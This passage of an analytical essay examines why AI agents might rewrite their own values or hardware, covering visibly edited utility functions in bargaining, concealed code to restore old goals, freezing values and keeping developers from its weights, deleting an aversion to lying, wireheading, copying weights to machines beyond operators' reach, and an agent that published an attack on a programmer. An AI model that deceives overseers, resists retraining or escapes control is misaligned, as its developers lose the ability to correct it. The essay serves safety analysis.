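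This doesn't contradict the theorem that a realistic agent, which judges the future by its present goals, will preserve those goals. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the world responds to an agent's actions but not to its edits to itself. That assumption fails when someone can read the agent's goals and respond to changes in them.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary promises. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AGI promises to reward Alice if she plays Nice instead of Mean. They give no numbers, so the payoffs here are only an illustration. The AGI gains 10 if Alice plays Nice and loses 3 if it rewards her. Alice gets 2 from playing Nice if the AGI rewards her and −1 if it doesn't. If she plays Mean, both get 0.

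Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI gets 7 if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it will break the promise. Alice can predict this, so she plays Mean. The AGI ends up with 0, although both would have preferred the deal.

Now suppose the AGI first edits its utility function, where Alice can see it, to add a penalty of 5 for breaking its word.

| Outcome | AGI's result by its original goals | AGI's result by its edited goals | Alice's result |
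|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice and the AGI keeps its promise | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Alice plays Nice and the AGI breaks its promise | 10 | 5 | −1 |

After the edit, the AGI prefers to keep its promise, because keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 5. Alice can count on the reward, so she plays Nice. Measured by its original goals, the AGI now gets 7 instead of 0. Any penalty above 3 would have had the same effect.

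A change of mind might not be enough here. The AGI could sincerely decide to keep its promise, but Alice can't see that decision, and the AGI could reconsider after she has played. If training had already taught it to value keeping its word, it would only need a way to show her this. Some theories of rational choice also recommend keeping a promise when being trusted to keep it was worthwhile. An AGI that followed one of these theories might not need the penalty, though Alice would still have to know how it made decisions. Miller and colleagues say the choice of theory probably matters in cases like these, but they leave it aside.

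Often the AGI could use an outside arrangement instead of editing its values. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes connecting agents to commitment devices such as escrow payments and legal contracts. The AGI could deposit the reward with a third party, who would pay Alice once she had played Nice. The AGI would still get 7 and Alice 2. An edit becomes more attractive when no third party can enforce the deal, for instance because both sides are AGIs more powerful than any court.

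### Reputation and proof

Even without a third party, an AGI may keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose it expects to make a deal like the one with Alice at every step, and its discount factor is 0.9. Breaking a promise saves it 3 now. If nobody trusts it afterwards, it loses future deals worth 0.9 × 7/(1 − 0.9) = 63. It will therefore keep its promises without editing its values, until cheating on a deal would save it more than 63.

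In the last section's example of a costly, risky edit, the benefit had to exceed about 61, so the AGI would need at least nine deals like Alice's to justify the edit. But an AGI that expects a long series of deals can usually rely on its reputation instead. The edit is therefore most useful for a single very large deal, especially with a stranger whom the AGI won't meet again.

The ability to edit itself could also make an AGI's reputation less convincing. According to Miller and colleagues, an AGI that had cheated someone could later regain people's trust by making itself honest. It would therefore have less to lose by cheating, and people would have less reason to rely on its good record. An AGI that could make itself honest but hadn't might also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. If everyone knew the spell existed, a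 defendant who didn't cast it before a trial would seem to have something to hide.

Alice doesn't need to be certain that the edit is real. If she thinks it is real with probability p, and that otherwise the AGI will cheat, her expected payoff from playing Nice is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is more than one third. But she has good reason to doubt the edit, because the AGI would get 10 instead of 7 if it could fool her.

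Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI could show Alice its code, or let a trusted program examine the code and report only the utility function. It might also rewrite itself to make its goals easier to read. These methods work best for an AGI with an explicit utility function. As Salib pointed out, an AI whose values are spread across billions of weights may be unable to find them itself, and it would then have trouble proving to others that it had changed them.

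Research on agents that can read one another's programs is a long way from solving this. In experiments reported in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), players with partial information about their opponents' programs chose programs to act for them, and cooperated more when the programs were more transparent. The paper warns of a large gap between these toy programs and neural networks such as language models, and suggests that tools for interpreting networks might help to close it. More transparency doesn't always help. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which agents that could fully inspect each other's code still reached unstable or counterintuitive outcomes. It also cites a study in which language models playing such games sometimes deceived each other.

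An AGI could also make a real edit and secretly arrange to reverse it. Miller and colleagues imagine it hiding a virus near its code to restore its old goals later. Alice could inspect its current goals and find nothing wrong. The edited AGI wouldn't want its old goals back, so it would have to spend resources searching for traps that its earlier self might have set. This search makes the edit less valuable to the AGI, as does any remaining fear among its partners that it will change back.

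### Threats and repeated edits

An AGI could make its threats believable the same way it makes its promises believable. Normally it would gain nothing by punishing Alice after she had played Mean, so she could ignore the threat. If it visibly gave itself a desire to punish her, she might play Nice, and it would never have to punish her. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, with this exception to goal preservation, in which a system adds a desire for revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, then reveals that desire to deter attackers.

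The same technique could help an AGI get more than its share in a bargain. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below $80 extremely painful will probably get $80, but two such agents will both leave with nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use", because it supports cooperation but also extortion and brinkmanship.

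An AGI could protect itself from blackmail by giving itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers. But blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how the AGI would distinguish it from hard bargaining, or from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. If the aversion were badly worded, the AGI might refuse deals that its original goals favoured.

A general commitment to honesty could also be a mistake. In another of their games, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if unsure. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence shows that the castle is weak. Suppose the AGI loses 2 in a raid and 10 if its castle is destroyed. The honest AGI loses the castle half the time, for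 an average loss of 5. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, the attacker stays unsure, and the AGI loses only 2 each time.

Some proposed edits aim to make threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents that respond to threats against a substitute goal as they would to threats against something they originally cared about. A blackmailer can then threaten the substitute, and carrying out the threat does less harm. This doesn't put the blackmailer at a disadvantage, but it works only if they believe the agent really cares about the substitute. Miller and colleagues describe a stranger plan for an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies later. The AGI visibly changes itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

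A series of reasonable edits can lead to a terrible result. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and each agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose that war would leave the universe with 100 of each product, while giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half the weight on each product, war is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150. Both allies therefore adopt the AGI's goals, and the original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips.

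To prevent this, the paperclip maximiser could have designed its first edit so that it would accept further changes only if they also improved the outcome by its original goals. But the thumbtack maximiser might then trust it less, since a later edit could more easily remove the value it now places on thumbtacks.

Miller and colleagues think that AGIs in a sufficiently harsh environment might give up nearly everything they originally wanted. Suppose each AGI puts a fraction p of its utility function's weight on goals that make others treat it well, and the AGIs with the lowest p die for lack of resources. Each must keep raising p to stay ahead, until p is close to 1. This requires many AGIs with the same technology, competition so fierce that a slight disadvantage is fatal, and no agreement to limit that competition. The first AGIs are unlikely to face all of these conditions, but they could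 easily face people who can switch them off, and that may be enough to make some edits to their values worthwhile.

### Accepting an edit under pressure

*Rational agents have universal drives* lists several agents that might agree to new goals because the alternative is worse. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. A defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid prison. Each would judge the change by its old goals, which it expects to achieve better with altered motives than if it refused.

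Miller and colleagues open their paper with a fictional example. Programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has made itself about as intelligent as a person, and ask what it can do to calm their fears. It considers promising to look after them, but realises it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably know this. It considers pretending to change, but thinks they would be too likely to catch it. So it rewrites its values to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off.

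Whether the AI needs to edit its own values depends on what its programmers can detect. If they could judge it only by its behaviour, it could keep its old goal and behave well for as long as it was weak. It needs to change the goal only if they can tell whether it has. But programmers who could see its values that clearly could probably change them themselves. Pressure may therefore give an AI a reason to cooperate with an edit more often than a reason to make one.

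Other agents can put pressure on an AI to change its goals without threatening it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists four factors that could lead an agent to change its final goals. One is other agents' preferences about those goals. People may want an AI to have certain goals, and it might change its own to satisfy those preferences, or even to frustrate them. Another is signalling to others, as with Alice. The remaining two, which are also on Omohundro's list, would apply even if the agent were alone.

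### Goals about goals, and goals that take up space

An agent might have a goal that concerns its own goals. Omohundro gives an extreme example, a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored in the system is set to zero. The system would do best by replacing its stored function with zero, but Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build it. Bostrom has a more ordinary example, an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Acting kindly wouldn't be enough for this agent, because it also wants the motive.

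Even so, an AI might not need to rewrite its weights to change its values. People who want to be more compassionate can spend time with those who need help, and their feelings may follow. Bostrom points out that someone can decide to have a child without particularly liking children, because they expect to love the child later. They may want to become someone who loves a child, or they may want the experience of parenthood and accept the change in values that comes with it. An AI could likewise choose experiences that would give it the motive it wanted. Choosing them for that purpose would count as direct modification, but it would be gentler than rewriting its weights and would give the AI time to stop.

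Bostrom also describes an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might make itself care about those agents, because doing so would be evidence that they had made themselves care about it. But Bostrom notes that it could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it cared. The agent doesn't need to change its motives because nobody inspects them, whereas Alice had to see that the AGI had changed.

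An agent might also delete part of its utility function to save space. Suppose the space used to store a rule for some rare event could otherwise add 2 units of utility. The event has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the rule would add 500 units if it did. The rule adds only 0.5 units on average, so the agent should delete it. Omohundro thinks such cases are unlikely. A neural network would gain even less, because its values and skills share weights, so deleting one value might free no space.

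Learning that a goal no longer applies doesn't give an AGI a reason to delete it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once someone settles the conjecture, the AGI will pursue the right thing without editing its goal, and it would remove the unused half only to save memory.

### Freezing values

An AI that expected motivation drift might want to switch off some or all of its learning, like the agent Everitt and colleagues considered. Deciding to stay the same wouldn't be enough, because the decision would depend on the learned values that were about to change. Switching off learning would be a direct modification, even though its purpose was to preserve the AI's values.

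Besides learning, damage and interference could also change a system's values. *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that systems will protect their utility functions from both, for example by storing extra copies in different places and guarding against intruders. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how far such precautions could go. They focus mainly on institutions run by AGIs, which they think could keep the same values for millions of years, but a single AI could use many of the same methods.

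Digital error correction can make accidental damage very rare. Suppose an AI stores its values in several copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, and follows the version most copies share. With three copies, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%. With five, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.001%. The AI would have to keep the copies far apart, because a meteor that hit a computer holding all of them would damage them together.

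Forethought points out that error correction doesn't prevent changes that arise when a system processes information correctly. If an AI comes to value something new because its learning algorithm is working as intended, the backup system will preserve the new value as reliably as the old one.

Resetting often is a less drastic measure than freezing. If a value loses 1% of its weight with each update, as in the earlier example, returning to the saved version after every ten updates would keep the value from falling below about 90% of its original weight. The AI would also lose the skills it had learned since the last reset, unless it kept them in notes, and those notes might influence its values.

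For the most important decisions, Forethought suggests giving several fresh copies of the original system the same evidence in different orders. If their conclusions depend on the order, something irrelevant may be affecting their judgement. A fresh copy could also read a summary of what the experienced system now wants, and object if acting on those wants would break a rule that the original never wanted broken. The experienced system could then keep learning while a copy that had barely changed supervised it.

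But it can be hard to tell drift from learning. A fresh copy may object to a conclusion only because it lacks the experience that led to it. Being too strict about drift is also dangerous. For example, a diamond maximiser frozen before it learned nuclear physics would keep its definition of diamond but never find out what was wrong with it.

An institution that was very afraid of drift could go further and refuse to consider any argument that might change its values. Forethought describes an extreme version that stops all progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology too. Even values that careful thought would show to be incoherent could then last indefinitely. An AI that did the same would be editing itself, or restricting its own thinking, so that it would never change its mind.

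Freezing would badly hinder an AI that still has much to learn, since it needs new facts and skills to pursue its goals. If its values were stored separately from its knowledge, it could freeze the values alone. Human values don't seem to work like that, and Forethought thinks an AGI's might not either. Freezing would make more sense for an AI that already knew most of what it needed, or that could leave the learning to other systems. Freezing also wouldn't stop developers from retraining the AI. To prevent that, it would have to keep them away from its weights, which they would probably notice and resist.

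### Removing an unwanted impulse

Someone who has decided to stop drinking may still want a drink every evening. They can avoid bars, and some people take a drug that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. More thinking may not help, because they have already changed their mind and the craving remains. An AI could have the same trouble with an impulse left over from training. Here the change of mind comes first almost by definition, since the AI must decide the impulse is bad before it has a reason to remove it.

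Bostrom notes that people's goals can be inconsistent and that some people might want to change them for this reason. Evolution and markets penalise circular preferences, like those in the Dominion card test, only when a competitor exploits them. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to go further, looking for every such weakness in itself and removing any that wouldn't take too many resources to fix.

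Bostrom is less sure that consistency is always worth the effort. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, it may lose little by keeping those beliefs. The same is presumably true of inconsistent desires. An AI would then have a strong reason to remove an impulse only if the impulse often interfered with something it cared about more.

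One such impulse could be a constraint its developers deliberately gave it. Suppose an AI wants to finish a research project, and its training has also given it an aversion to lying. A certain lie would be worth 10 to the project, but the aversion counts 15 against it, so the AI doesn't lie. It then considers deleting the aversion so that it can lie. If it is averse to any lie it might ever tell, the plan is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the AI rejects it. If it is averse only to a lie it is about to tell, the aversion doesn't count against the plan, which is worth 10 minus any downsides of the edit, and the AI may delete the aversion and then lie.

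A built-in revulsion to self-change has the same weakness, since Omohundro's AI could get around it by building another agent. To make a constraint last, designers would have to make the AI care about keeping it. The AI might then resist when the designers wanted to correct the constraint.

The risk of milder measures also depends on the impulse the AI is trying to manage. An AI that gets distracted too easily can ask another program to keep it on task, which is no cause for worry. An AI that wants to get around its aversion to lying can ask another program to write the lie. This leaves the AI's own values unchanged, but its developers are no safer than if it had edited them.

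It may not be clear which motive is unwanted. A drinker might choose in the morning to erase the craving for alcohol, and in the evening to erase the guilt about drinking. An AI with conflicting motives could make opposite edits depending on which motive was guiding its thoughts at the time, and whichever edit it made first could settle the conflict permanently.

### Easy reward

An AI might also edit itself simply because it would find the result rewarding. Herd and colleagues call this wireheading, a term from a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven. The story drew on experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the pleasure centres of animals' brains. Omohundro writes that the rats refused food and sex and kept pressing the button that delivered the stimulation.

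Herd and colleagues divide wireheading into two kinds. Their implant that produces constant ecstasy is motivation hacking, because it changes what the owner finds rewarding. Representation hacking changes how the agent sees the world, so that its goals appear to come true. A different implant could leave its owner's goals alone but create a convincing illusion that they had been met, so someone who wanted a happy family would experience one without having one. Herd and colleagues give the example of an AI that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is less trouble than looking after real ones.

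Herd and colleagues see people's use of euphoric drugs as the closest human equivalent of motivation hacking. Most people don't put drugs above everything else, but they think this is partly because existing drugs can't provide rewarding experiences for long. An AI could give itself something whose only real drawback is that it would stop pursuing its other goals. They admit that their evidence of representation hacking is weak. They mention the popularity of video games, as well as Buddhism and similar traditions, which teach people to reinterpret what happens to them. Reinterpretation sounds more like a change of mind, since a person can do it by reflection and practice. It may make an agent content with less, but an agent that wants the largest possible reward would still prefer to edit itself.

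An agent that fully predicts the consequences of hacking its motivation, and judges them by its present goals, should decide against it. The same foresight may not prevent representation hacking. If the AI's goal is loosely defined, it can correctly predict a future full of simulated bunnies and still approve. Its designers would have to define the goal so that simulations didn't count. That is especially hard if the AI learns values by association, because a good simulation resembles the real thing in most ways and will probably acquire some of its value.

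Herd and colleagues also discuss a rule, which they credit to Everitt and colleagues, that would stop an agent from seeking only the evidence it wants to see. Suppose the AI that looks after a forest thinks there is a 60% chance that the forest is healthy. If a fair inspection will settle the question, the AI should expect a 60% chance of becoming certain that the forest is healthy and a 40% chance of becoming certain that it isn't, so on average its estimate stays at 60%. If it plans to feed itself fake pictures of healthy trees, it can expect its estimate to rise to nearly 100%, so the rule forbids the plan. The rule would still have to allow actions that really improve the forest, such as planting trees. Herd and colleagues think this approach could work but might be complex enough to add risks.

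Researchers disagree about whether motivation hacking changes an agent's goal. Herd and colleagues treat it as a goal change. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent judges any new goal by its old one, so an agent that cared about the forest would refuse. If it accepts, they say, people were wrong about its goal, and it only ever wanted to maximise the number in its memory that measured its progress. It looked after the forest because that increased the number, until it found an easier way to increase it.

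Both accounts could be right about different agents. If an AI ignores the shortcut for months, tries it by accident and then can't stop, experience has changed what it wants. If it takes the shortcut as soon as it understands what the shortcut does, it probably wanted the number all along. The hedonistic agent, which scores each future moment by the goals it will have then, doesn't fully fit either account, because it replaces its utility function but chooses the same way it always has. A person who accepts the implant may be another case, since they already wanted pleasure along with many other things, and the implant satisfies that desire so fully that the others stop mattering.

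The answer affects how much developers can learn from an AI's good behaviour. If a shortcut changes the AI's goal, its earlier care for the forest was real, and keeping it away from the shortcut might preserve that care. If it wanted the number all along, its developers would have learned almost nothing about its motives from years of careful forestry, because an AI that loved the forest would have done the same work. An AI that wanted the number would also have a compelling reason to edit itself as soon as it saw how, without any emergency or failed attempt at reflection.

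## Why an AI would change its hardware, and what that does to its values

An AI that is content with its values may still want better hardware. It might rent extra processors, for example, only to finish its work sooner. Although hardware is the lowest layer of an AI, replacing it can leave the AI's values unchanged. Whether it does depends partly on how the AI changes its hardware, but more on whether what the AI has learned can be transferred to another device.

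### Four ways to change hardware

The simplest change is to add machines. An AI with money and an account at a cloud provider could rent processors by the hour, then use them to think for longer or to run more copies of itself. It would need little help from anyone besides the provider. The main risks are that it wastes the money or that its copies interfere with one another's work.

An AI could also move by copying its weights and code to other machines and starting up there. The new machines might be faster, or out of its operator's reach. The files are large but manageable, since a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Getting access to them is harder because developers guard them. If the AI's instructions are in a separate file and it fails to copy that file, it will start up with the same learned values but without the rules it used to follow.

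Redesigning its chips could bring an AI much larger gains, but it would need far more help. Even OpenAI relied on two other companies to make Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. According to OpenAI (2026), Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI couldn't have started from scratch without Broadcom. An AI would have trouble arranging this help in secret. If testing missed an error in the design, every chip would have it, and new software might not be able to work around it.

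The riskiest option is to alter the machine the AI is running on, for example by replacing a memory module or running the processor above its rated speed. This might repair a fault or make the AI a little faster, but it would usually require a technician or a robot, and a mistake could stop the AI halfway through. This kind of change can also happen by accident, as with the Mars rover in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An AI that can move to another machine can make the change more safely by leaving first and returning when the work is finished.

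### The same weights on different chips

On a digital computer, weights are numbers in a file, and any suitable chip can do the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests of the company's Jalapeño chip on three openly available models: GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. At peak output, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with. ServeTheHome's conference report, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), notes that none of the three models was designed for Jalapeño.

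Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out its main calculations on a particular chip. OpenAI's engineers, working with the company's coding agent Codex, got the three models running at high performance within two months. A faulty kernel could change how an AI behaves, but the AI or its developers could catch many of these faults by comparing the new machine's outputs with the old one's.

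Even with correct kernels, the outputs may not match exactly, because computers round their numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number after 256 is 258. A computer that adds 1 to 256 in this format gets 257 and rounds it back to 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real errors are much smaller than this. But two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can still get slightly different results. A language model scores each possible next word, and if the top two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change which word it picks, which may then change the rest of the text. An AI equally inclined to obey or refuse might obey on one chip and refuse on another. Nothing obvious would make such errors consistently favour either choice, so they look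 more like noise than like new values.

Switching to a less precise format is a bigger change. OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 in MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits. Each block of weights shares a scale, and the size of a weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. If the scale is 1, a weight of 2.4 becomes 2 and a weight of 2.6 becomes 3. The conversion therefore edits the weights, even if the AI or its operator thinks of it as a way to save memory. Developers would normally check that the converted model still worked well, but those checks could miss a small shift in what it favours.

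If the number format of its weights stays the same, an AI can check a move to new hardware much more thoroughly than it could check an edit to its values. It can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, before and after the move. If the two match, the weights are almost certainly identical. The checksum would reveal even one flipped bit, which could change a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 to about 0.504 or to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. The AI wouldn't need to understand what any of its weights do to run this check.

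### Mortal computation

These checks assume that what an AI has learned exists as a file, but in some analogue devices it doesn't. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) discusses a distinction that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced in 2022. Knowledge in an ordinary program is immortal, because another machine can run the same weights if the first one fails. In mortal computation, the learned weights work only on the device that learned them, and the paper quotes Hinton's conclusion that the computation "dies with the hardware".

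Suppose each part of an analogue device multiplies its input by an adjustable setting and by a factor that manufacturing imperfections make different in every device. In the original device, one part has a factor of 1.2 and has learned a setting of 5, so its effective weight is 5 × 1.2 = 6. In a second device, the same part has a factor of 0.8, so copying the setting gives a weight of only 4. The second device needs a setting of 7.5 to reach 6. An engineer who could measure every factor could correct the settings, but there might be billions of factors, and they might change with temperature or depend on one another.

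People would accept this inconvenience to save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a device is more efficient when it computes with its own physics than when it uses digital circuits to imitate that physics. Learning can compensate for the flaws in each device, but the trained network is then tailored to those flaws. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a learning method that might suit such hardware. Standard training sends error signals backwards through the network, and an analogue device would have to convert its signals to digital form to calculate those errors. The newer method runs the network only forwards, so it avoids that conversion.

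An extreme example is the nanowire network described in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023). A manufacturer can make one by putting a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on a surface, where they settle into a different arrangement every time. Electrical signals can strengthen or weaken the junctions between wires, and can break or reconnect single wires, so the network stores and processes information in the same place. An ideal device of this type would multiply a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 grid in one step, while a conventional processor needs about a million multiplications. Rager and Webster think in-memory processing could improve both speed and energy efficiency about a hundredfold.

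For an AI on such a device, replacing the hardware would mean replacing its values too. It couldn't copy itself directly. It could train a new device on its responses to many examples, but the new device might match those responses and still behave differently elsewhere, as with the agent that learned to collect keys. A backup of the settings would work only on the original device, and would become less useful as that device aged. Even a repair could alter what the AI wants, because a new part would lack whatever the old one had learned, and the remaining parts would have to adjust to it.

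The objection that an AI could safely experiment on copies therefore fails for mortal computation, and the comparison with brain surgery is much closer. Such an AI would have good reason to think for a long time before letting anyone alter its hardware, and an unusually strong reason to protect the one device it had.

Some designs fall between the two extremes. Rager and Webster expect people to train nanowire devices with a separate digital computer, which finds the best control signals for them. The computer could save those signals, giving the owners a digital record of what the device had learned. The owners could restore that record to the same device after a failed experiment, but not to a new one.

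Rager and Webster argue that a digital computer might not be able to simulate the wires, because simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible. They acknowledge that the technology may develop too slowly to matter. In 2023, nanowire networks had mainly short-term memory, and Rager and Webster knew of no method that trained them only by changing their junctions and wires. A brain-like AGI wouldn't necessarily need such a device, because "brain-like" in Byrnes's account describes how a system learns and gets its motives, and ordinary chips could run that kind of learning.

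### Reasons that don't require new values

Speed is the most obvious reason for an AI to want different hardware. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast as the comparison systems. If the same held for a whole project, 36 hours of model time would shrink to between 10 and 21 hours. More capacity would also let an AI work on many problems at once or keep more of a long task in memory.

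An AI might also want to survive, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish a project if it no longer exists. Copies in distant data centres would protect the whole system from accidents, just as they would protect its values from corruption.

Finally, an AI might want to be independent of its operator, who can switch it off, retrain it or refuse it more processors. Rager and Webster write that an AGI could seek power as a step towards almost any goal people gave it. Companies already seek this kind of independence without changing their goals. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the chip to gain computing capacity, lower its costs and depend less on Nvidia, the leading supplier. On OpenAI's podcast, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said, "If you do your own chips, you control your destiny." Nvidia can't forbid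 a customer to build chips, however, whereas an AI that left its operator's machines would probably be doing something the operator had tried to prevent.

An AI that wants its values to stay exactly as they are could find all four reasons compelling. In the earlier example of a costly, risky edit, the edit was worthwhile only if its benefit exceeded about 61, mostly because it might damage the AI's values. If a hardware change had the same cost and chance of success but no chance of damaging values, its benefit would only have to exceed 5/0.9, or about 5.6. Real hardware may cost far more, but the obstacles would be money, permission and the danger of discovery, and an AI could face all of those without doubting its goals.

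A digital AI might change its hardware long before it edited its values, and even before it changed its mind about anything important, since reflection can't make a processor faster. Before changing its hardware, it would probably try more efficient code, which it could test in minutes. After that, renting a few more machines may be easier than improving its software further.

New hardware can affect an AI's values indirectly. A value that lost 1% of its weight with each update would halve in about 69 updates. At one update a day, people would have more than two months to notice, but hardware ten times as fast would cut that to about a week. More memory might also lead the AI to train a larger network, which would put its learned values at risk even though the chips themselves were harmless.

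A hardware change that preserves an AI's values perfectly could be worse for people than one that alters them. If the AI moves to machines its developers can't reach, any mistakes in its values move with it, and nobody can correct them.

### What AI systems now contribute to chip design

AIs already help design the hardware that later AIs will run on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that uses Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. The agent suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). The chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. The gain was small because other design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

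AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23% by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. Automatic tests compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

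A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips, though he didn't quantify the gain. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the agent to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A human programmer supplies the instructions, some starting code and the scoring program, and only correct versions advance to the next round.

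OpenAI used its own models on the Jalapeño chip. ServeTheHome reports a 56% improvement over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies bfloat16 numbers, and a matrix unit that was 10% smaller. Once the chip existed, AI also wrote kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' versions. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design until it was ready for manufacture. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast.

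Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and that its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The AI also wrote the firmware and kernels. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) points out that Redwood is still a prototype. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture by loading a new file. An AI with control of an FPGA could redesign part of its hardware without a factory, almost as easily as it edits code.

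In November, AI agents produced Frostbite, a new processor architecture. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) adds that people picked the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so some of the gain was specific to the programs the agents had practised on, but most of it carried over.

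People chose what to optimise, and the AI searched for ways to do it. None of these systems set out to improve itself, so this is engineering work rather than direct modification, even when the result will run the AI's own successors. The projects show that an AI with a reason to want better chips could do much of the design. They also show people checking less of the work as it happens. Brockman said OpenAI's models found optimisations that its engineers could have found themselves, though it might have taken them another month. As a deadline approached, the team let the models continue and looked at the changes afterwards, rather than stopping to look at them first.

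## What existing systems do when they can alter themselves

Some AI systems help design chips for later systems. Some can also alter parts of themselves, including the files that describe their character, the code around their models and, in a few experiments, their weights. The behaviour of systems that can alter themselves is the nearest thing to direct evidence on whether an AI would start with mild changes and make drastic ones only for a good reason. This evidence is hard to interpret because people decide which parts each system can change.

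### Agents that can edit their own character

OpenClaw is a framework for running AI agents, often on their owners' machines. Each agent has a folder of text files that shape its behaviour. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains, AGENTS.md holds the agent's operating instructions, MEMORY.md holds its long-term memories, and SOUL.md sets out its persona, tone and limits. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the framework adds SOUL.md to normal sessions, so an agent that edits this file changes instructions it will later read.

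The standard SOUL.md file for OpenClaw agents includes an instruction for agents to update it. One published copy reads "This file is yours to evolve" and requires the agent to tell its user about any change. An agent that rewrites its character is therefore at least partly following instructions.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often agents that can alter themselves do so. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that most of these agents run out of public view, so the best evidence is what they leave behind, such as posts and blogs. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes only one agent, whose owner read the files it had been updating on its own. The agent had written at length about its owner. It had permission to rewrite its whole character, but most of its SOUL.md was still the standard text, with a short added section on things it had learned.

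In a more troubling case, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a Python plotting library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the agent's SOUL.md file, which included the rules "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent's anonymous operator claimed to have given it very little guidance, and didn't know when those two rules had appeared.

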